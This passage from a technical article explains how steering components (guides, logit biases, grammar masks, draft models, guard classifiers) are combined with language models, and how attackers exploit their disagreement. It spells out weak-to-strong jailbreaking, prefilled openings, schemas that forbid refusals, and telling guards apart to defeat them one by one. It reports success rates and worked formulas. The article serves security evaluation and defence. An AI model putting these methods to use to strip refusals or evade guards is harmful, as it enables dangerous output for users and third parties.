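# Attacks that exploit disagreement between a language model and the model that steers it

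## What a steered language model is and what disagreement means

A steered language model is a language model whose output a second component changes during generation. Many AI products work this way. A company may leave its chatbot's main model unchanged and add a smaller model that raises or lowers the chance of particular words, a rule that narrows the vocabulary, or a classifier that stops some answers before the user sees them. Each component processes the same text separately, and the components disagree when their results differ. An attacker can search for texts or settings that cause disagreement and try to make the wrong component determine the output.

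The *steered model* is the main language model. A *guide* is a model or rule that changes the steered model's word probabilities during generation. A *guard* is a classifier that reads prompts, answers or both and blocks some of them. The *combined system* is the steered model together with its guides and guards, as the user encounters it. *Disagreement* means that two components would give different outputs or judgments for the same text.

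### Tokens, logits and sampling

Language models operate on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that stops at "Hello wor". The small open model OLMo2-1B receives the tokens "Hello" and " wor", and gives the obvious continuation "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because " world" was always a single token in its training text. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03, sixty times as much. Two components that split the same text differently can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

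For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit $z$. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is five units higher is about 148 times as probable. A guide that adds a few units to a rare token's logit can therefore make that token the most likely one.

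The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of picking. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter. With random sampling, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so whether a model refuses a request is a matter of probability. Because each token becomes context for the next, a change in the first few words can alter everything after them.

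### What alignment training changes

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. The first, pretraining, teaches a model to continue text from a very large collection. The resulting *pretrained model* has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The second stage produces an *aligned model*, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) summarises the common version of this second stage. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards high-reward answers while keeping it close to the model it started from.

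The resulting change seems to affect rather few tokens. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning data and found that, in one case, 78.9% of token positions stayed unshifted and only 5.5% shifted outright. This is indirect evidence about refusals, since the training concerned reasoning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Wherever a pretrained model of 70 billion parameters had no clearly most likely next token, an aligned model of 8 billion parameters supplied a single word. A small number of stylistic words such as "Sure" was enough to bring the large model into the narrow range of outputs typical of aligned models. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise intervened only where the next-token distribution was widely spread. With 20% of their tokens steered, strong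 pretrained models such as Qwen3 matched or beat versions with heavy alignment training.

This makes guides cheap and effective. It also means that an attacker may need to win at only a few positions.

A *jailbreak* is an input or setting that gets a system to produce what its developers trained or built it to refuse. Researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the system answers under attack. This rate depends on who judges the answers, how many tries the attacker gets, and whether the attack is *adaptive*, meaning that its designer knew the defence. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, instead measured the cost of jailbreaks when it tried to get four frontier models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, whereas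 the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Robustness also varies within one model. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's site, said that breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Developers respond by combining defences, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual combination as refusal training inside the model plus filters on its inputs and outputs.

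### Why developers steer from outside

Retraining the main model changes its behaviour directly, but it is expensive and can reduce the model's general abilities. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that developers also have to repeat it whenever the goal or the model changes. With a small guide, developers can replace the guide and leave the large model unchanged. They can do this even without access to the large model's weights (its internal parameters), because most guides need only its next-token probabilities.

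The idea took shape in three steps. In 2020 Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a model of 345 million parameters to write text under a "desired" or an "undesired" label. Bayes' rule then gave the probability that each candidate token would keep the text in the desired class, and these probabilities reweighted the output of GPT-2 XL, a model more than four times as large. A year later Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models, an "expert" in the wanted kind of text and an "anti-expert" in the unwanted kind, and added the difference of their logits to those of the steered model. With GPT-3 Ada, whose interface exposed only the top 100 tokens, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. The third step was proxy-tuning, in which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took a small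 aligned model as the expert and its own pretrained version as the anti-expert:

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z + z^{+} - z^{-}\right)$$

Here $z$ denotes the logits of the large steered model, $z^{+}$ those of the small aligned model and $z^{-}$ those of the small pretrained one. Proxy-tuning the pretrained Llama-2 70B with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models closed 88% of the gap between it and the version that Meta aligned directly.

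Results varied widely across the tests behind that average. Toxic completions fell from 67.4% to zero, the same as for the directly aligned model. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, which closed only about half the gap to the directly aligned model's 51.8%. The experiment did not include any attempts to defeat the guide.

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that the external steering methods GeDi and DExperts need separately trained models and extra computation at every token. The relative overhead is smaller when the steered model is much larger than its guides. The requirement that all the models share a vocabulary has also weakened, so a far wider range of models can now guide a given model. Hayase and colleagues converted models to work byte by byte, then guided Llama-3.1-8B with two OLMo2 models of one billion parameters each. Llama's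 score on arithmetic word problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the small expert alone reached only 51.9%.

### The formula behind steering

Why should the difference between two small models make a good guide for a third? The answer comes from the mathematics of alignment training. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete answer. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference model from which training starts, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for the answer. Training looks for a new model $\pi$ that earns a high reward while staying near the reference:

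$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

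Rafailov and colleagues solve the problem in a few lines. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one average, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a candidate solution, with $Z(x)$ as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one:

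$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it reduces the expression to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}) - \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the optimum. To get $\pi^{*}$, we multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale, an operation called an exponential tilt.

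A small $\beta$ means strong steering. If one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, the tilt multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. As $\beta$ grows, the steered model approaches the reference model. Papers use the letter λ in opposite ways. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses λ for what is called β here, so a large value means gentle steering. Einbinder and colleagues multiply the score by λ, so a large value means strong steering and zero means none.

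The formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare answers. The remaining log-ratio of the aligned model to the pretrained one acts as a reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, stress that this holds for any fine-tuned model, however its developers trained it. We can therefore read proxy-tuning as extracting a reward from the two small models and using it to tilt the large one.

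But the result is an identity. Any pair of models with a shared vocabulary yields a log-ratio, even a badly aligned pair, so whether the extracted reward favours safe answers has to be tested. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in four model families, using safe and harmful answers to the same harmful queries. The log-ratio was higher for the safe answers in every family, which is also why an attacker with access to both models can gain by reversing its sign.

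Suppose a pretrained model refuses a request with probability 0.2 and its aligned version refuses it with probability 0.9. The odds of refusal go from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. Applying the log-ratio at half strength multiplies the pretrained model's odds by 6, which gives a refusal probability of 0.6. Applying it at double strength gives 0.997. Neither change requires retraining. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes an existing method, decoding-time realignment, that uses this approach to imitate models with other values of β.

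The formula applies to complete answers, but a real system has to choose token by token. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale the probabilities at each token instead. When the steered model is itself the pretrained half of the pair, full-strength steering returns the aligned model exactly. The proof guarantees less for a larger steered model, such as one with 70 billion parameters, because the result is then an approximation, and Zhou and colleagues describe the bound on its error as loose.

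### Measuring disagreement

The same two refusal probabilities serve to define disagreement in numbers. Let $P$ be the model that refuses with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1, and let $Q$ be the one with 0.2 and 0.8. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.9-0.2| + |0.1-0.8|\right) = 0.7$$

The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the distance is 0.01 on some prompt, the models' chances of producing a harmful answer to that prompt differ by at most one percentage point.

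The KL divergence weighs ratios instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15$$

In the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 1.36. The order matters because each version averages over the outputs of the model that comes first.

Both numbers need careful interpretation in safety work. If one model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and another gives it once in a hundred, their total variation distance is only about 0.01. But an attacker who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of success against the second model and almost none against the first.

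Averaging over a long answer can hide a large disagreement at a single token. Entesari and colleagues write the KL divergence of a whole answer as a sum over its tokens. If two models have a divergence of 1.15 at the first token, where a refusal would begin, and agree on the next 199, the average per token is below 0.006. The divergence is also measured on text that the steered model would write. An attacker chooses the prompt, and can sometimes choose the opening of the answer, so a low divergence on ordinary text is weak evidence of a low divergence on the text an attacker would pick.

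Stronger steering increases the effect of the guide's mistakes. Einbinder and colleagues consider a guide whose safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, are off by at most η. With an exponential tilt of strength λ, the output distribution can differ from the intended one by a total variation distance of up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$. When η is 0.1, this bound is 0.05 at strength 1 and 0.46 at strength 10. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) found scoring errors in reward models, which developers also reuse as guides. Changes as small as misspellings or repetition can make these models misjudge an answer.

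A combined system can also fail when none of its parts is faulty, so testing each part separately doesn't show that the whole is safe. Suppose that on some prompt the steered model refuses with probability 0.9, the small expert with 0.9 and the anti-expert with 0.99, so all three look safe. The proxy-tuning formula multiplies the steered model's odds of refusal, 9, by the expert's odds, 9, and divides by the anti-expert's, 99. This gives odds of about 0.82, so the combined system refuses only 45% of the time. The anti-expert's near-perfect refusal rate makes the combined system refuse less because the formula subtracts the anti-expert's logits. Such prompts may be rare in ordinary use, but attackers search for them.

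## How the models are combined and what an attacker can reach

The rule that combines the models can by itself make a system less safe than its parts, so an evaluator's first step is to list the components, the rule, and everything an outsider can change. Four rules are common, and they produce very different results from the same disagreement. We can compare them by starting with a steered model that begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and an answer 10% of the time, then adding a component that favours the answer.

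### Adding and subtracting logits

In logit arithmetic, the guide produces a number $g_i$ for every token, and the system adds it to the steered model's logit:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \alpha g_i$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guide's influence. In proxy-tuning, $g_i$ is the small aligned model's logit minus the small pretrained model's. A guide can also be a fixed list of numbers. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting that adds a value between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the developer names.

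Either the steered model or the guide can determine the output, depending on how large the guide's adjustment is relative to the steered model's logit lead. The steered model's 9:1 odds of refusing amount to a logit lead of about 2.2. If the guide adds 1 to the token that starts the answer, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 77%, and if it adds 3, the rate falls to 31%. Real guides can overturn strong preferences. When Liu and colleagues steered pretrained Llama-2 models with a small expert in arithmetic word problems, more than 99.7% of the outputs gave the final answer after four hash signs, a format that only the expert had learned.

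The formula doesn't determine which model is the steered one. Liu and colleagues point out that the same sum describes a small expert steered by the difference between a large and a small pretrained model. On one set of Python problems, their combination of a 70-billion-parameter model and a small code expert scored 50.6%, while the expert alone scored 53.6%. Since a combined system can do worse than its guide, it is worth testing both the guide and the steered model on their own.

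Adding logits makes sense only if position $i$ stands for the same token in every list, so the models need a shared vocabulary. The byte-level method of Hayase and colleagues removes this requirement for tokenizers that use byte-pair encoding, which the vast majority of current open-weight models do. If the text so far is "hypot", the method lists every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce for a text beginning with "hypot", where only the last token may run past the end. It computes the model's probability for each sequence, groups the sequences by the byte that follows "hypot", and adds up each group. This gives a probability for each of the 256 possible next bytes, and each entry stands for the same byte in every model.

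The list stays short because only the last few characters can have more than one valid split into tokens. On 100-character passages, the method needed an average of 0.72 more tokens of computation than ordinary tokenization. Writing a whole text byte by byte is slower, but an attacker who needs only a few sentences can tolerate the delay.

Hayase and colleagues also averaged the byte probabilities of three small models instead of adding logits. The average scored 97.8% on arithmetic and 83.6% on a reading test, compared with 97.4% and 84.5% for the best single model on each. The choice of method matters for safety. If one of three models always refuses and the other two never do, the average refuses a third of the time, whereas in a sum of logits, one model's extreme score can outweigh the other two.

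### Drafting by one model and checking by another

Speculative decoding is a way to make a large model faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model (here the steered model) checks them all in a single pass. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, list Google's AI Overviews among the products that use it. If $p$ is the draft model's distribution and $q$ the target's, the system accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability

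$$a(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

After rejecting a token, the system discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the target model than under the draft model.

Suppose the draft model starts an answer 80% of the time and a refusal 20% of the time, while the steered target model starts an answer 10% of the time and a refusal 90% of the time. The check accepts a drafted answer with probability 0.1/0.8, or one in eight, so 10% of replies start as answers. It accepts every drafted refusal, which accounts for 20% of replies. In the remaining 70%, it rejects a drafted answer and substitutes a refusal. The total is 90% refusals, the same as the target's own rate. Under this strict check, the output always follows the target's probabilities, and disagreement between the models only slows generation. Here the system accepts 30%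 of the drafts, or one minus the total variation distance of 0.7.

Many operators can choose a looser check. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's serving software TensorRT-LLM, which can accept a draft token if its probability under the target model exceeds a set fraction of the probability of the target's top token. The draft model then partly determines the output. Users can't easily tell which check is running, so the evaluator has to ask the operator.

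Strict checking protects the wording of the answer, but an attacker may have other goals. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) distinguishes changes in safety behaviour from information leaks, in which observable drafting patterns reveal something about the text. The attack in *Mistletoe* (2026) increases disagreement between the draft and target models until drafting saves little time, while leaving the answers largely the same.

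### Masking forbidden tokens

Developers often need output in a fixed format, such as a JSON record that another program will read. A schema or grammar describes the format, and at every step a parser works out the set $A$ of tokens that may come next. The system then sets all other logits to minus infinity:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i \ \text{ if } i \in A, \qquad \tilde z_i = -\infty \ \text{ otherwise}$$

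The softmax distributes all the probability among the tokens in $A$. The rule determines which tokens can't appear, and the steered model chooses only among the rest. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a mask removes continuations altogether, while prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting only change their probabilities. If the mask excludes every token that could start a refusal, the steered model's 10% chance of answering becomes 100%.

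*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures how far a mask pushes the model from its own distribution. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of $s$ before masking, the KL divergence at that step is $-\ln s$. This is 2.3 for the 10% above and 6.9 when the only allowed token had a probability of one in a thousand. At many positions in a structured output, the rule allows only one token, so the model has no influence on the choice.

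*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking a model's output to fit a format generally produces a different distribution from letting the model write freely and keeping only the outputs that fit. Suppose a model picks openings A and B equally often, and its free continuation fits the format 1% of the time after A and 99% of the time after B. Only 1% of the free outputs that fit start with A. With a mask, half of the outputs do, because the mask checks only whether each token is legal now, not how likely the model is to reach a legal ending. A schema can therefore lead a model to produce text that it would almost never write freely, and only tests with the real mask will find it.

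### Gating answers

A gate leaves generation alone and puts a guard around it. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, describe the usual version, in which one guard scores the prompt and another scores the answer. If both scores are below their thresholds, the user receives the answer unchanged. Otherwise the user receives a fixed refusal or an empty reply. Write $G(y)=1$ when the guards let answer $y$ through and $G(y)=0$ when they block it. Then, for a given prompt,

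$$P'(y) = P(y)\,G(y), \qquad P'(\text{refusal}) = P(\text{refusal}) + \sum_{G(y)=0} P(y)$$

All the blocked probability moves onto the refusal, and the answers that pass keep the probability they had. This separates a gate from the method of Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*. Their system goes back whenever the guard flags a passage and generates that passage again. Under their assumptions, it samples from the steered model's distribution restricted to acceptable outputs and rescaled to add up to one:

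$$P_G(y) = \frac{P(y)\,G(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\,G(y')}$$

The difference matters when the guard makes mistakes. Suppose a jailbreak has cut the steered model's refusals to 20%. In 60% of cases the model gives a harmful answer that the guard catches, and in 20% it gives one that the guard misses. With a gate, the user gets a refusal 80% of the time and a harmful answer 20% of the time. Rescaling removes the caught answers and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.4, so the user gets a harmful answer half the time. Regenerating until an answer passes gives the attacker extra tries against the guard. Limiting the number of tries reduces the problem. If the system refuses after two failed tries, the user in this example gets a harmful answer 32% of the time. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses such a limit and abstains once the tries run out. Kang and colleagues prove upper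 bounds on risk, but they define risk by the guard's own score, so the bounds don't cover harmful answers that the guard scores as safe.

The guard can turn an answer into a refusal, but it can't make a refusing model answer. A harmful answer gets through only when the steered model writes it and every guard misses it. Wrongful refusals also add up across the models. How often they happen depends on the thresholds, so the written description should include those. McKenzie and colleagues set their thresholds so that each system refused 15% of harmless queries, a rate they call impractically high for most applications.

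A guard's block replaces the model's reply with a fixed text, so an evaluator can count the guard's refusals separately from the model's own. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 disguised harmful requests in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The guard blocked 28 and the model refused 34 of the rest, so the guard produced only 45% of the 62 refusals that would be credited to it in a results table.

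### When one system uses several rules

Real systems often combine these rules, and some override others. A mask sets a forbidden token's score to minus infinity, and adding a finite number doesn't change that, so no guide can restore the token, not even a protective one. For example, a guide that adds 20 to the refusal token's score has no effect if the schema forbids that token. A guard that reads the finished answer can still block it, because its refusal doesn't pass through the mask. Strict drafting reproduces the checker's distribution, so if an operator attaches a protective guide only to the draft model, the check cancels the guide's effect on the text.

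### What an attacker can reach

An attacker with the least access can only send prompts and read the replies. Zhang and colleagues assume such an attacker in their study of speculative decoding, one who knows roughly which target model is running but not the draft model or the acceptance rule. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes these users from attackers who can send many queries and improve their prompts after each reply. The survey also describes attackers who never interact with the system directly and instead plant text in web pages or emails that the system will later read.

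Developers who call a model through its programming interface can change more, and an attacker may register as one. OpenAI's page lists settings that correspond to all four rules, although support differs by model. Token biases are a small guide that the caller writes, and a bias of 100 multiplies a token's odds by about $10^{43}$. Output schemas and user-written grammars are masks. The caller can also submit predicted text, which speeds up the reply where the generated tokens would match it, much as a draft does. Moderation is a guard that either blocks or returns a score that the developer's own software has to act on. The interface can also return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, which is enough to run an outside guide, since Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 with only the top five.

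Some interfaces also let the caller write the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide stored in 2025, recommended this for enforcing formats and skipping preambles. Because refusals usually begin in the first few tokens, a caller who writes those tokens can skip the point where the model would have refused. Anthropic's newest models now reject prefilled answers and forced tool calls, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, though most customers can still use output schemas. When a safety classifier declines a request, the reply names the category. For most categories, developers can have requests declined on Claude Fable 5.2 retried on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. If a developer turns this on, the older model is part of the combined system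 and needs the same tests.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can read every logit, compute gradients, attach any guide and delete any guard. Open components can also endanger a hosted system, because an attacker can test attacks on them first.

McKenzie and colleagues arrange these possibilities in a grid with two axes. One is separability, meaning how far the attacker can deal with each component alone:

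- With *separable* access, the attacker can run the model and each guard individually.
- With *semi-separable* access, every query goes through the whole system, but the attacker can tell which component blocked it.
- With *inseparable* access, the attacker sees only the final result.

The other axis is opacity. An attacker can see only the decision or sampled text of a black-box component, but can also read the logits and compute gradients of a white-box component. The two axes are independent. For instance, OpenAI's moderation model is a separable guard because it is offered as a separate service, but its weights are hidden.

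Inseparable access is hard to enforce. A guard often refuses with the same sentence every time, while a model's own refusals vary, and a block before generation arrives sooner than one after it. An attacker can use either clue to work out which component refused, which makes the system semi-separable and lets the attacker defeat the components one at a time. The refusal categories that help honest developers handle errors can reveal the same information.

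### Supplying the guide and writing the prompt

Which defences are relevant depends on whether the attacker supplies the guide or only writes prompts, a distinction the grid leaves out. An attacker who supplies the guide can choose $g$ freely for any request. The steered model's training against harmful requests is then one term in a sum, and the attacker sets the others. An attacker who can only write prompts faces a fixed guide, and has to find a text that the guide gets wrong and that still gets a useful answer from the steered model. Closing interface settings stops some attackers from supplying a guide but does not prevent attacks through prompts. Training the guide on adversarial prompts helps against those attacks, but is useless if the attacker replaces the guide.

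Someone other than the user may supply the guide or the schema. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider attackers who tamper with model files, packages or plug-ins before a developer installs them, and a downloaded guide could be tampered with in the same way. With masks, the schema and the prompt often come from different parties. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, call the prompt the data plane and the schema the control plane, and note that in agent software a service component often supplies the schema. An evaluator should record who controls each channel and whether any guard checks the schema as well as the prompt.

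The table gives the main failure to test for under each rule and level of access.

| Rule | Prompts only | Interface settings | Open weights or control of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit arithmetic | Prompts on which the guide lowers the refusal rate or fails to raise it | Token biases that outweigh a protective guide; log-probabilities that let an outside guide work | A reversed or malicious guide that removes refusals |
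| Drafting and checking | Harmful drafts that pass a loose check; loss of the speed gain, as in *Mistletoe* | Predicted text that a loose check accepts | A replaced draft model or a loosened check |
| Masking | Harmful requests to which the developer's own schema allows no refusal | A schema that forbids refusals or forces the opening of the answer | Any mask the attacker likes, with no guard reading it |
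| Gating | Texts that the guards pass and the model answers | Guards that only score; replies that reveal which component blocked; retries on a weaker model | Removal of the guard; rehearsal on a copy of it before an attack on the hosted system |

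## When the attacker supplies the guide

An attacker who runs an open-weight model can turn proxy-tuning against it by using a small unsafe model as the expert and that model's safe version as the anti-expert. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) named this attack in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. It steers the large model only through the disagreement between the two small ones, so it needs no special prompt and no change to the large model's weights.

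### How a small model overrides a large one

At every position, the attacker computes

$$\tilde P(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{strong}}(y)\left(\frac{P_{\text{weak unsafe}}(y)}{P_{\text{weak safe}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $Z$ is again the rescaling constant and $\alpha$ the guide's strength. Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, one that begins a harmful answer and one that begins a refusal. The strong model complies with probability 0.05, the weak safe model with 0.1 and the weak unsafe model with 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$, the answer gets a weight of 0.05 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.45, and the refusal gets 0.95 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.106. After rescaling, the combined system complies about 81% of the time.

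The large model's odds against complying are 19 to 1, but the guide multiplies the odds of complying by 81. If further safety training reduced the large model's compliance rate to 1%, the combination would still comply 45% of the time, and raising $\alpha$ to 1.5 would bring that to 88%. If the small safe model complied 1% of the time instead of 10%, the guide's factor would rise from 81 to 891, and the original large model combined with the guide would comply 98% of the time. So a developer who trains a small model to refuse more often can unintentionally give attackers a better tool against a larger model in the same family.

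Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) explain theoretically why this works in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*. They treat alignment as a distortion of an earlier distribution, which the attacker wants to recover. Their proof assumes that the small unsafe model estimates this earlier distribution correctly on average, and that the small safe model correctly predicts the large model's average output. The formula with $\alpha = 1$ then predicts the earlier distribution better than the aligned large model does. The improvement in average log-probability is at least the KL divergence of the unsafe small model from the safe one, about 1.76 in the example, and no other rule can guarantee more. Real models meet these assumptions only roughly, and the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows.

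### Why the opening tokens matter most

Zhao and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a copy they had fine-tuned to answer over 95% of malicious questions. The unsafe copy wrote answers of up to 256 tokens, and the researchers computed both models' next-token distributions at each position. Averaged over 500 samples, the KL divergence between these distributions was highest at the start and then fell. The models shared about half of their ten most probable tokens at the start and over 60% later.

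Because of the overlap, a token leading towards a harmful answer is often already near the top of the safe model's list, so the guide only has to move it up a few places. Once the answer is under way, the two small models mostly agree, the ratio of their probabilities approaches one, and the large model writes the rest from its own knowledge. But the unsafe model chose every token in this experiment, so the falling curve shows that a safe model will continue a harmful answer already in progress. Forced openings exploit the same weakness.

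Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that safety training concentrates on the start of a response because a pretrained model can finish a refusal by itself once it has the first few words. Training on an example refusal raises the logit of each correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.95 for an unexpected first word with $p = 0.05$, but only 0.01 for a predictable later word with $p = 0.99$.

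Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the later words are nearly certain. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but not to near certainty, so they call this only a "soft" version of the assumption. A token with a probability of 0.5 still gets half the full push, so the mechanism probably explains only part of the concentration. They also found that a short harmful passage inserted into a refusal could redirect the model even after a long stretch of refusing. A guide can therefore also do damage at later positions, which a defence that protects only the opening will miss.

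Newer training methods spread the effect of safety training over more of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. The difference between its aligned and unaligned versions extends across the assessment and peaks near the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that its model diverges strongly from the original throughout responses to safety-related prompts, but changes little on general ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect without retraining. Penalising the tokens that a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B favours over its aligned version kept the divergence higher than ordinary decoding did. Against models like these, a hostile guide would probably have to override the large model for longer, so more of the answer would come from the small one. The divergence curves can't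 confirm this because they were measured without an attacker.

### The 2024 result and its retests

Zhao and colleagues first circulated the attack in 2024. They tested five open models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and on the 100 questions of MaliciousInstruct, and reported success rates of 99% to 100% for every model on both sets. The attack raised the share of AdvBench requests that Llama 2 70B answered from 0.2% to 99.2%. With a pair of guides of only 1.3 billion parameters each, it still reached 74.0% against that model.

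The results on five models are weaker evidence than they sound, because three of the models already answered most of the AdvBench requests without any attack (85.0% for Vicuna 13B, 92.1% for InternLM 20B and 67.7% for Baichuan2 13B). Only the two Llama 2 models had strong refusals to overcome. The attack also relied on harmful fine-tuning of the guide. When Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary pretrained model as the unsafe guide, success against the Llama 2 models fell to between 35% and 40%.

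In October 2026, Qian, Zhou and colleagues retested the method on newer models in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*. On AdvBench, it succeeded 82.1% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, but only 21.9% against Qwen2.5 7B and 5.7% against Gemma 2 27B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the method succeeded 82.7% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B. These results call for some caution because the retest served as a baseline for a competing attack, though Qian and colleagues did adjust the guide's strength for each model.

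A low attack success rate does not prove that a model is robust. Lu and colleagues tried weak-to-strong jailbreaking on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with more extensive safety training, and used a trained classifier to judge the answers. The attack succeeded less than 30% of the time. When they changed only the rule for combining the three models, the success rate rose to that of the small unsafe model alone.

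The original formula is unreliable for very small probabilities. Suppose the weak safe model gives a meaningless token a chance of one in a million, and the weak unsafe model gives it one in a thousand. The formula multiplies the token's probability by 1,000, even though both numbers may be noise. If the large model had given the token a 0.01% chance, its weight becomes 0.1, about the same as the refusal's weight in the earlier example. The new rule divides only where the guide lowers a token's probability, and adds a limited amount where the guide raises it. In the two-token example, it produces 89% compliance instead of 81%. Part of gpt-oss-120b's apparent resistance therefore came from a numerical weakness in the attack.

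The 2024 experiments leave some doubt about whether the attacker gets the large model's abilities or just the small model's answer in longer words. The attacked Llama 2 models' answers shared few exact phrases with those of the small unsafe model, but the average sentence-similarity scores were between 0.79 and 0.87, where 1 means identical. Mathematics gives a cleaner test because the answers are either right or wrong. Lu and colleagues attacked a Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained to refuse maths questions, using an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model as the "unsafe" guide. On 300 competition problems of medium difficulty, the small model solved 37% by itself. The attacked large model solved 55% under the new rule and between 46% and 51% under the weak-to-strong rule. The original 70B solved 52% before the refusal training. The attack therefore recovered ability that the guide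 did not have, at least where the refusal training was a light addition on a harmless subject.

### Turning safety training around

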